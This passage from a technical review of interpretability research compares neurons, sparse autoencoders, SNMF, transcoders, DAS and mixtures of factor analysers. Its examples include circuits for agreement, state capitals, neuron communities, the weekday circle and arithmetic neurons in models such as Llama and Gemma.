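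SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. At an input of −1.28, this number is 0.22 and the result is −0.28, the lowest value SiLU can take. The slope there is zero, so an ordinary gradient assigns no effect to anything that contributed to this input. RelP holds the 0.22 fixed, so it passes the full −0.28 back.

Gated neurons need one more correction, because each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. RelP halves the gradients so that the effects add up to 6. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments. Since Arora and colleagues test the finished circuit by ablation in the unmodified model, any inaccuracy in RelP can lead to a poor choice of neurons but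 can't inflate the circuit's score.

With both changes, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching SAEs on the MLP outputs. In a five-token sentence, 200 nodes are less than 0.01% of the 2.3 million available. Neurons also did well when the researchers found the circuits from single sentences instead of pairs. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, neurons again beat the MLP outputs by a wide margin and came close to SAEs, and wider SAEs made little difference.

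Even in a small circuit, a neuron can be useful for agreement and still be polysemantic. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, which is what agreement requires. But another in layer 19 takes negative values on plural subjects in English and positive values, less cleanly, on some Spanish and Portuguese verb forms.

The count of 200 also leaves out the attention blocks, which are not nodes in this test and run normally. Attention may carry the information that "secretaries" is plural to the end of "The secretaries near the cars" without adding to the neuron count. Attention is also left out of the counts for SAEs on the MLP outputs, so the comparison is fair, but the result covers only what the MLPs contribute. The connections are harder to reduce than the neurons. A circuit built from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons needed about 100,000 connections between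 them to exceed 80% faithfulness, far more than anyone could inspect.

Agreement is a very simple behaviour, tested on sentences built from templates with two possible answers. A model needs it in almost every sentence, so training may well produce neurons dedicated to it. Equal results on this task do not show that neurons and SAEs would do equally well on tasks that need rarer or more abstract concepts.

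### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also tried a task with an intermediate step. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first work out that the state is Texas, then recall that its capital is Austin. They wrote 50 questions of this kind and traced circuits in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold, and they hand-picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

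They then multiplied the values of each group by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups, all except "state". When they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model named another state's capital. Changing one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of the 50 questions.

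These interventions change the neurons' own values, so they are evidence that the model uses those neurons. The evidence for the grouping is weaker. The categories match those of an earlier study of a different model by Lindsey and colleagues, and a researcher who knows the categories can find neurons to fit them among 257 candidates. Some neurons fit their groups loosely. For example, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un". The steering results show that the groups have roughly the right effects, but not that each neuron stands for the concept in its group's name.

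### Neuron groups that recur across text

In the experiments described so far, people chose the behaviour first. But Marks and colleagues also built an automatic pipeline that used clustering to pick out thousands of behaviours and then found SAE circuits for them. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, also searched without choosing behaviours in advance, but for groups of neurons. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million passages of web text, Wikipedia and mathematics, and looked at the prediction after the last token of each. They scored each neuron by the size of its value times the gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

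From these lists they built a graph that connects two neurons if they appear together more often than expected by chance. For example, if two neurons are each on the list for 1% of ten million passages, they would appear together about 1,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. The researchers required an excess of at least eight standard deviations, so this pair would need about 1,250 joint appearances. They then used the Leiden algorithm to divide the graph into densely connected groups, or communities. Because one setting tends to miss unusually large or small groups, they ran the algorithm at six levels of detail and pooled the results, keeping communities of up to 128 neurons.

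Each community then had to pass three tests on new passages. All three use zero ablation at the last token and measure the KL divergence between the predictions before and after:

- Removing the community must change the prediction, with a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Removing nearly all the MLP neurons in the tested layers must also change it by at least 0.7, because otherwise those layers do not matter for this passage.
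- Removing the same neurons but keeping the community must preserve the prediction, with a divergence of at most 0.2.

If the model had been certain of its next token, a divergence of 0.7 would mean the token's probability fell to about 50%, and a divergence of 0.2 would mean it fell to about 82%. We say "nearly all" because the last two tests leave 17 "always on" neurons in place. These neurons rank among the top five of their layer on more than a fifth of the passages.

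One community makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. It has six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. To check how general it is, Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 passages ending in "an", regardless of whether the community had passed its tests on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping the six and four always-on neurons, but removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. The probability of the top prediction, which averaged 0.57, changed by an average of 0.42 when the six were removed and 0.08 when only the six and the always-on neurons were kept.

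Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly the whole MLP in those layers, which gave a median of 3.15. Some of the other neurons probably promote words that don't fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

The six neurons are also largely interchangeable. On 100 passages, removing all six gave an average divergence of 4.56. Keeping only the one in layer 14 reduced this to 0.68, and also keeping the one in layer 5 reduced it to 0.07, close to the 0.06 of the full group. But removing any single neuron from the full group, even the one in layer 14, made almost no difference, which Shilov and colleagues describe as redundant voting. Ablating one neuron at a time would therefore make all six look unimportant. Other communities depend on one neuron. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

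"Sufficient" has a weaker meaning here than in the agreement experiments, because the six neurons are far from producing the behaviour alone. They can replace the MLPs of six layers at one position, while the MLPs in the other 26 layers, all the attention blocks and everything at earlier tokens keep running.

### How much the groups cover

Shilov and colleagues pooled all the communities and found that, on 10.3% of new passages, at least one community passed the three tests for at least one layer. This share fell to 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons still covered 6.7% of the passages for at least one layer.

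Even poorly chosen groups would have some coverage. In a separate run on one million passages, the researchers shuffled the neurons of each layer among the communities, keeping the communities' sizes and layers the same. The shuffled communities covered 2.9% and the real ones 9.9%, so about seven percentage points depend on having the right neurons together. The baseline is probably this high because one neuron can sometimes pass the tests for one layer by itself, and shuffling doesn't change that. The 2.9% applies only to the one-layer criterion, so it can't be used as a baseline for the 3.3% for twelve layers.

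A language model sorted 5,281 of the communities, all from a single level of detail, by what they do:

| Behaviour | Share of covered passages | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases ("each other") | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppressing or promoting one token | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing split words | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Vocabulary of one topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
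| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Anything else | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Grammar stands out because a small number of communities covers many passages. The agreement benchmark therefore tests a kind of behaviour for which small neuron groups work especially well. Topics and retrieval show the opposite pattern. Communities at this level of detail cover 5.7% of all passages, so those for retrieval and computation cover at most about 0.17%, or one passage in 600. The labels are approximate, as Shilov and colleagues caution, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain differences this large.

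The other 90% of passages, and most factual recall, may also have small neuron groups that this method missed. Two neurons are connected only if they appear together at least five times, and a particular fact may come up less often. A topic can make many words slightly more likely without changing any one prediction enough to pass the tests. The method also ignores neurons that act at earlier tokens, and each run of Leiden puts a neuron in only one group even if several behaviours use it. Shilov and colleagues therefore present their coverage as what this method found, not as an upper limit. They did not run the same tests on SAE latents, so it is unclear whether learned features would cover more.

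These results are consistent with the assumption behind SNMF's 1% rule, that layers write concepts with few neurons. Many of the communities use fewer than ten neurons over two or three layers, well below the 143 that the rule allows a factor in a single layer. But SNMF finds neurons with large values, whereas this method finds neurons with a large effect on the prediction. When Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their values alone, coverage dropped from 9.9% to 2.7%, slightly below the shuffled baseline. This is not a direct test of SNMF, which does not pick five neurons per layer, but it suggests that the neurons that explain most of a layer's activity are often not the ones that determine the next token.

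### Do circuits belong to a task?

A circuit can pass ablation tests and still describe a task poorly. Ablating a part that every task needs will damage the task being tested, even though the part isn't specific to it, and a circuit that works on average may combine neurons that each matter for only a few examples. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore measures specificity (whether a circuit matters more for its own task than for others) and consistency (whether the same nodes recur across a task's examples).

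They used six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of nodes with the largest estimated effects. A task's circuit consists of the nodes selected for at least half of its examples.

With attention heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes, the task's circuit made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. These circuits were not specific to their tasks, since ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's. With neurons as nodes, the task circuit's share fell to 3.9%, but the circuits were task-specific. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's.

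The 3.9% and the 200 neurons that were enough for agreement can both hold if a small set of neurons does the computation common to all examples of a task while many others handle the content of each one. The top 10% in Gemma-2-2B is about 24,000 neurons per example, and most of them probably have tiny effects that vary from one example to the next. Agreement sentences are also much more alike than science questions.

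The choice of neurons also depends on the method used to estimate their effects. RelP and a version of integrated gradients produced different neuron circuits for the same task, and on average only 16% of the neurons in at least one circuit were in both. Redundancy like that of the "an" group could explain some of this, since different subsets can do the same job. A faithful circuit shows that its neurons are enough to produce the behaviour, but doesn't rule out other sets that would also be enough.

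SAE latents did not resolve the conflict between consistency and specificity. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani built circuits from public SAEs on the residual stream and found them about as specific as neuron circuits. The latents were somewhat more consistent (17.3% of them were shared, compared with 9.4% of neurons in the same model), but most of the difference came from addition.

The latent circuits were also ten times smaller, with 226 latents on average compared with 2,242 neurons, and ablating them had similar effects. Much of this difference comes from how Li and Subramani set the sizes. For each example, they took 10% of all 239,616 neurons, or about 24,000, but only 10% of the latents that changed between the example and its altered twin, or about 1,100 to 3,100. The latent circuits for individual examples therefore started out 8 to 22 times smaller. The error terms also made up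 between 6% and 53% of the variance, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani held them at their original values throughout, so any information in them survived every ablation. The experiment shows that ablating a few hundred latents can affect a task about as much as ablating a few thousand neurons, but not that a task needs ten times as many neurons as latents.

A shared circuit can miss latents that matter for individual examples. In one task, the model has to complete sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with the correct name, here "Frodo". Ablating the 256 latents that most examples shared left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top latents made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template and that the latents that select the name differ between examples.

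### Transcoders

Another kind of learned unit combines features of neurons and SAE latents. A transcoder takes the vector h that enters an MLP and predicts the MLP's output from it:

c = ReLU(W_enc h + b)

MLP output ≈ c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + … + c_m d_m

A transcoder has nearly the same equations as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. It acts as a substitute for the MLP, wider than the original and trained to keep most of its units off. Like a neuron, each latent reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another back to it. But the latents are learned from data, as in an SAE, and need not correspond to any neurons in the model.

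Unlike an SAE on the MLP output, a transcoder can use different latents for two patterns of neurons that write the same vector, as long as the inputs differ. A transcoder can reproduce an MLP with plain ReLU neurons exactly by copying those neurons. It only improves on this copy if it finds units that are active less often or are easier to understand, so it is less useful for behaviours that already depend on a few neurons.

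Like SAEs, transcoders have some reconstruction error. Unlike SAEs, they can also produce the right output by steps that the MLP doesn't take. A circuit of transcoder latents then describes the transcoder rather than the MLP, so researchers have to check it by intervening in the original model.

Cross-layer transcoders extend the idea by letting a latent read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of several later ones. Lindsey and colleagues used them in the capitals study, and Arora and colleagues found similar categories using neurons in a different model. This suggests that the learned latents were not essential for this task, though no one has compared the two on the same model and questions. Arora and colleagues point out that the paper introducing the cross-layer tracing method included a neuron baseline, but it selected neurons by the size of their activations instead of by gradients.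 Such a baseline probably makes neurons look much worse than they are, judging by the coverage that Shilov and colleagues obtained from activation size alone.

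## Evidence from concepts that occupy several dimensions

SNMF and SAEs both describe activity with one-dimensional features, yet some concepts seem to fill a plane or a larger subspace. The best-studied example is the days of the week, which researchers have examined with SAEs, SNMF and distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method for finding subspaces. It is easy to confuse the question of whether a set of one-dimensional features can represent a plane with the question of whether a few neurons can write to it.

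### Finding the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle with SAEs, although no single latent represents it. If a concept fills a plane and an SAE has only two latents in that plane, both would have to be active on most tokens about the concept, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE is therefore likely to learn many latents pointing in different directions within the plane, with only a few active at a time. Neighbouring latents then have similar directions, so searching for similar decoder columns should find the plane.

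Researchers grouped sparse autoencoder latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder columns, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along their main axes of variation. The days of the week and the months each formed a circle in the right order in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the 20th century in GPT-2. The circles usually appeared along the second and third axes. The first axis corresponded to intensity and set the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

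Engels and colleagues ranked the groups without knowing what each represented, using two scores based on their definition of an irreducible feature. One measures how strongly a point's two coordinates depend on each other, even after the rotation that makes them most independent. The other measures how many points lie close to a single line. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Few of the other groups had an obvious meaning, and Engels and colleagues do not know whether irreducible features with a clear meaning are rare or their method misses them.

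A model could contain a circle without using it. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar questions about months, about as many as guessing would give. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of the day questions and 143 of the month questions, and Mistral answered 31 and 125. In these two models, Engels and colleagues moved the activation at the day's token to another day's position on the circle and set the part of the activation outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day.

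In layer 8 of Mistral, the plane from the SAE latents worked nearly as well as one fitted with labelled data. It put the new answer ahead of the old one by an average of 2.01 in the model's scores, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. When both planes were applied to layer 6 instead, the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. SAE latents can thus lead to a plane that the model uses, if someone groups them first.

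### The cost of covering a circle

Suppose a concept can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1, and m features point in evenly spaced directions around it. If only one feature is active, the best it can do for a point at an angle φ from its direction is to have strength cos φ, which leaves an error of length sin φ. The worst points lie halfway between two features:

worst relative error = sin(π/m)

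This is 0.43 for 7 features, 0.26 for 12 and 0.09 for 36. Halving the error takes about twice as many features.

The error disappears when two neighbouring features can be active together, because every point between them is a nonnegative mixture of the two. Halfway between two of seven features, each has a strength of 0.55. The price for an SAE is a slightly higher L1 penalty, which averages

tan(π/m) / (π/m)

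where 1 is the lowest possible value. The average is 1.27 for 4 features, 1.07 for 7, 1.02 for 12 and 1.003 for 36. Adding latents always lowers the penalty, but by less each time. This agrees with an experiment in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), in which SAEs trained on points from a circle slightly reduced their loss by covering it with more latents, each active less often. The paper warns that an SAE may spend latents in this way at the expense of rarer features. SNMF has no penalty on active factors, so its loss gives no reason to use more than the three that can rebuild any point in a plane.

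Neither method's output marks which features belong to the same concept. Engels and colleagues grouped features by direction, which works only if the directions are similar enough. When m features are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of cos(2π/m), which is 0.87 for 12 features, 0.62 for 7 and zero for 4. Their search is therefore good at finding circles that an SAE covers with many features, but it can miss circles covered with only a few.

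### Seven spokes

An error of 0.43 matters only if activations occur between the seven days. In the text Engels and colleagues examined, the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. But when they wrote their own prompts, "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

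Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested that reading on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations of the seven days. In layer 2, they moved a day's activation along the curve in equal steps and measured the effect near the end of the model. Steps close to a day changed very little, but the effect grew quickly between days, so the output moved around the circle in seven jumps. The areas of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day like spokes. Earlier work had found low sensitivity around activations that real text produces, so the high sensitivity between days suggests that the model does not normally use those parts of the curve.

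Time of day does not fill the arcs between weekdays either. In prompts such as "It was 3 pm on Monday", clock time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases with no connection to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time of day by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the weekday plane changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model does represent time of day outside that plane.

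A point between Monday and Tuesday could instead mean that the model is unsure which day it is. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and found that most activations stayed near the spoke of one of the two days. When the sentence favoured neither day, the activations were 21% to 27% closer to the centre.

These results fit one-dimensional features better than the circular plots do. Seven features that point at the seven days would leave no large gaps, and uncertainty would appear as a lower strength, which both SNMF and SAEs can represent. Other features would have to account for the surrounding words, which in web text shift all seven days together. Activations for the same day were spread over 0.65 of the circle's radius, and subtracting the common shift reduced this to 0.23.

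The evidence for separate states has limits, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the sevenfold pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday words, although a weaker pattern remained without them. Low sensitivity may also not be a reliable sign that activations are normal. The days of the week are discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour or temperature could behave differently. The angles between the seven spokes also still preserve the calendar order, even if nothing lies between the spokes, and a list of seven labelled features leaves that order out.

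### What SAEs do with curved shapes

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked at concepts with many values, including years, ages, colours and temperatures. (A manifold is a smooth shape, such as a curve or surface, inside a larger space.) They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape and is active for every value.
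- In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch, and latents for different stretches are rarely active together.
- In dilution, many overlapping latents cover the shape, and no small group accounts for all of it.

A small example shows why a sparsity penalty works against capture. Suppose the days of the week lie on a cone, at (1, cos θ, sin θ), where the first coordinate is the same for all days. Three features, (1, 2, 0), (1, −1, 1.73) and (1, −1, −1.73), can represent every day exactly with nonnegative strengths that add up to 1. Each feature has length 2.24, so after scaling the decoder columns to length 1, the L1 penalty is 2.24 for every day. With one latent per day, the penalty is 1.41. It therefore favours seven latents that each stand for a day over three that together contain the whole circle.

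Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens, and found dilution. Reconstructions of the shapes kept improving as they allowed more latents, well past the number of dimensions each shape has. Individual latents behaved like local detectors. For years, most of the SAEs learned some latents that were active for years with a particular last digit and others that were active for a particular decade. For weekdays, latents were selective for particular days, with boundaries that depended on the type of SAE.

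To group latents into shapes, they recommend looking at which latents are active together instead of which point the same way. They use an Ising model, from physics, that gives every pair of latents a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two are active together more often than their frequencies and their links to other latents explain, and negative if they are active together less often. Latents that capture a shape together should have positive couplings, and latents that divide it up should have negative ones. In both cases the couplings are strong, so the latents form a group.

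In a very small test on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings separated the concepts clearly but cosine similarity did not. Applied to a whole SAE, the procedure recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround because latents that respond to several concepts blur the couplings. The couplings are also based only on activity, so a group still needs a causal test like the one for the weekday plane.

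### Shared and exclusive neurons

SNMF describes the weekdays differently, as overlapping groups of neurons. Shafran and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 small with sentences about units of time, then repeatedly factored the results into fewer factors. Factors for single days merged into broader ones, such as a "weekend" factor that was active on "Saturday", "Sunday" and "weekend", and finally into one for days of the week. This is the reverse of feature splitting, where a larger SAE has several features in place of a smaller SAE's single feature.

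They also counted how many of their strongest neurons the seven day factors shared. All seven had a core of neurons in common, each day had some neurons of its own, and Saturday and Sunday shared more with each other than with the rest. To test what these neurons do, Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that" and amplified one group at a time. The table gives the change in the model's scores (logits) for the names of the days:

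| Neurons amplified | Own day | Average of the six other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −2.7 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −3.1 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.4 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.3 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −1.2 |
| Shared by all days | +4.7 to +6.0 for every day | |

The shared neurons raise the scores of all seven days, and each day's exclusive neurons favour that day, mostly by lowering the scores of the others. Two small exceptions are that Thursday's exclusive neurons also raise Wednesday's score by 0.6, and Saturday's raise Sunday's by 0.7. The test has no control with random neurons, and the published scores cover only the seven days, so the shared neurons could also be promoting other time words.

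We can use the same scores to look for the circle. If each day's exclusive neurons pushed the output towards that day's place on an evenly spaced circle, they should also raise the neighbouring days by 62% as much as the day itself. They raise the day itself by 2.3 on average, so the neighbours should gain about 1.4, but they lose 1.2 on average. Days two or three places away lose 1.8. The neighbours' smaller loss is a weak sign of calendar order, but the overall pattern looks more like seven competing options than positions around a circle.

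This is expected from how the factors divide the neurons. If no two days share an exclusive neuron, the exclusive parts of the seven factors are all perpendicular to each other, and days whose exclusive parts have the same length are all equally far apart. By the definition of Engels and colleagues, such a feature is reducible, unlike the weekday circle. Both descriptions can be right because they apply to different spaces. The output matrix W_V can turn seven perpendicular patterns of neurons into seven output vectors arranged in calendar order around a plane. Measuring the angles between those output vectors would show whether it does.

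Merging factors also loses the order of the days. On a circle, Saturday is as close to Friday as to Sunday, but a hierarchy has to put the weekend in one branch and Friday in another. SNMF is better than an SAE at showing that the days belong together, since shared neurons link them without any clustering afterwards, but its output doesn't show how they are arranged.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

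*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B does not work out "three days after Friday" by rotating Friday's position on the weekday circle by three-sevenths of a turn, although the circle suggests that a model could. The study used DAS, which learns the subspace through which a variable chosen by the researcher, such as the starting month, affects the output.

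Take two prompts, "two months after April" and "six months after October". If a subspace holds the starting month, copying its content from the October prompt into the April prompt should make the model answer "December". With an orthonormal basis of the subspace as the columns of R, the new state is

h_new = h_April + R(Rᵀh_October − Rᵀh_April)

Everything outside the subspace is unchanged. DAS adjusts R by gradient descent to make the swap give the expected answer as often as possible. Researchers then report how often the swap succeeds on prompts not used in training.

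At the last token of the prompt, just before the MLP of layer 18, Feucht and colleagues could swap the starting day or month, and the number to add, with over 95% success. Just after that MLP, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the answer instead. The subspaces had 8 dimensions for weekdays and months, and 16 for hours and ordinary addition. All four tasks showed this change in the same layer, which suggested they share a mechanism.

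The model answers questions about months by ordinary addition and then converts the sum into a month. Copying the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model tend to answer "February", the second month, because 14 is two more than 12. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem often made the model answer 14. Copying from month questions with the sums 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although the answer to both is September.

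The model represents the sum by the sum's position on several circles at once. On a circle of period T, the sum n has the coordinates cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 for weekdays or 12 for months. The sum 14 has the same position as 4 on the circle of period 10, and its position on the circle of period 2 shows that it is even. The circle of weekdays does appear at the last token, but only around layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

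The researchers then looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write to these subspaces. For each neuron's output vector v, they computed

ω = ‖Rᵀv‖ / ‖v‖

which is 1 if v lies entirely in the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. A random vector would have a value of about 0.06 for a 16-dimensional subspace in Llama. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons exceeded 0.4 for addition. For weekdays there were 15 and for months 16, all of them among the 28. Setting the 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero left it at 86%. The remaining loss came mainly from large numbers, so the threshold probably missed some neurons with long periods.

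The neurons fall into separate clusters, one for each period. The cluster with period 2 has two neurons, one that responds to odd sums and one that responds to even sums, and they write in opposite directions. Removing only these two neurons made the model assign more probability to answers next to the correct one. In the cluster with period 5, each neuron writes a fixed vector in a plane, scaled by the neuron's value, and the vectors add up to one that points to the answer's remainder after division by 5. For 18 + 4 = 22, the remainder is 2, which is 144 degrees around the circle.

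Shilov and colleagues also ranked neurons by their estimated effect on arithmetic prompts, a method independent of DAS. The top 40 included between 61% and 93% of the neurons from the DAS analysis, depending on the task. This makes it less likely that the 28 neurons are a side effect of how DAS chose its subspaces. But the neurons align only partly with the subspaces. A neuron with ω = 0.4 has only 16% of the squared length of its output vector inside the subspace, so it could also have other functions.

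This is the clearest known case of a subspace of several dimensions that is also neuron-sparse, and its 28 neurons are far fewer than the 143 that an SNMF factor may use in Llama. But a factor fixes the proportions between its neurons, and here the proportions encode the answer. In the cluster with period 5, a different mixture of neurons is active for each remainder. SNMF would need at least three factors to cover the plane, or five to give each remainder its own, and the researcher would again have to notice that these factors use the same neurons. The natural unit here is a group of neurons whose weights can vary independently, which neither a single factor nor a single latent provides.

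### Regions with their own subspaces

Another option is to make subspaces the units from the start. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do this with a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. (Its "factors" are unrelated to those of SNMF.) MFA divides the activation space into K regions. If an activation x belongs to region k, the model describes it as

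x = μ_k + W_k z + noise

Here μ_k is the centre of the region, the columns of W_k are R local directions, and z gives the position along them. An activation near a boundary can belong partly to several regions. Rotating the local directions within the subspace they span does not change the model, so the meaningful unit is that subspace rather than any single direction.

They trained MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using R = 10 and 100 million activations each. The largest MFA for Llama has 352,000 vectors of length 4,096, or about 1.4 billion numbers. Some regions were broad, such as one for film and book genres, with local directions for fantasy, television and detective stories. Others were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose local directions separated sports leagues from committees and historic registers.

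How MFA would treat a circle depends on K, the number of regions. A single region with two or more local directions can represent the whole weekday plane as one unit, which no single SAE latent or SNMF factor can do. With many regions, each day could have its own, and the connection between the days would again be missing. The published regions show some of this splitting. When the researchers compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours, 61% had at least one neighbour on the same theme and 20% had three. A concept such as emotion was spread over several neighbouring regions.

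Steering also works differently, by moving the activation part of the way towards a region's centre instead of adding a direction to it. In tests like those for SNMF, steering this way had a median score about twice that of public SAEs in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, with layer 8 of Llama as an exception. Supervised directions trained with ReFT-r1 and plain prompting both scored higher still. Using more regions did not consistently improve the scores.

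Shafran, Ronen and colleagues also report that 96% of an average MFA decomposition, measured by length, was interpretable, compared with 29% for SAEs. However, they used different standards for the two methods. They counted an SAE latent as interpretable only if its public label fitted the text. For the local part of an MFA decomposition, people judged whether an activation's nearest neighbours shared a concept that distant activations lacked. Public labels often describe the wrong thing, which probably explains part of the gap.

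A fairer comparison uses causal tests with known variables. RAVEL, a test set that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, asks whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as the country of a city, without changing others, such as its continent or language. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) includes RAVEL and a multiple-choice task in which the variable is the position of the correct answer. Most methods in the benchmark supply a set of features, and a procedure called desiderata-based masking then uses labelled examples to choose which features to swap. "Masking alone" in the table means choosing among the raw coordinates, without learned features. The scores are percentages:

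| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | Masking alone | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
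| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

SAE latents beat the raw coordinates in only two of the eight rows, both times narrowly, even though the coordinates are not learned features. DAS scores highest in six rows, and MFA in the two for continents. MFA had one advantage over the SAEs, because the researchers trained these MFAs on the benchmark's own training examples, whereas the SAEs were general-purpose.

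When masking could select only the centres of regions and not the local subspaces, Gemma's scores on continent, language and country hardly changed, but its score on answer position fell from 80 to 39. So Gemma encodes a city's continent mostly in which region the activation is in, and the position of an answer in where the activation lies within a region.

The raw coordinates that Mueller and colleagues call neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. The benchmark therefore gives no direct evidence about MLP neurons, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that neurons match SAEs. It does show that public SAEs lack some good features for a causal variable, because DAS finds them in the same activations. Running the same masking procedure on MLP activations, with neurons, SNMF factors and SAE latents as the candidates, would test the two families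 directly.

### Few neurons, many neurons or none

How much of a multidimensional concept a neuron-based method can detect depends on how the concept's subspace gets its content. In layer 18, only a few neurons carry the subspace for the sum. SNMF should be able to find those neurons if the training text contains enough arithmetic, although it would split each circle into several factors. DAS succeeded because the researchers already knew which variable to look for.

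In other cases, no MLP writes the subspace at the token a researcher studies. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral copies the day to the last token of the question in layers 15 to 17. In Llama, the number to add arrives there at layer 15. Only attention moves information between tokens, so attention put both there. SNMF on the MLP of layer 18 would find only the neurons' response to this information, which is mainly the sum. An SAE on the residual stream just before that MLP has access to the day and the number separately. An MLP may have written the day at its original token, so SNMF may be able to find the same concept at one token but not at another.

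The hardest subspace for SNMF to express would be one that an MLP writes with thousands of neurons, each contributing a little. No published weekday experiment has confirmed an example. Shilov and colleagues suggest that computations spread across many neurons in this way could explain some of the text that their neuron groups did not cover.

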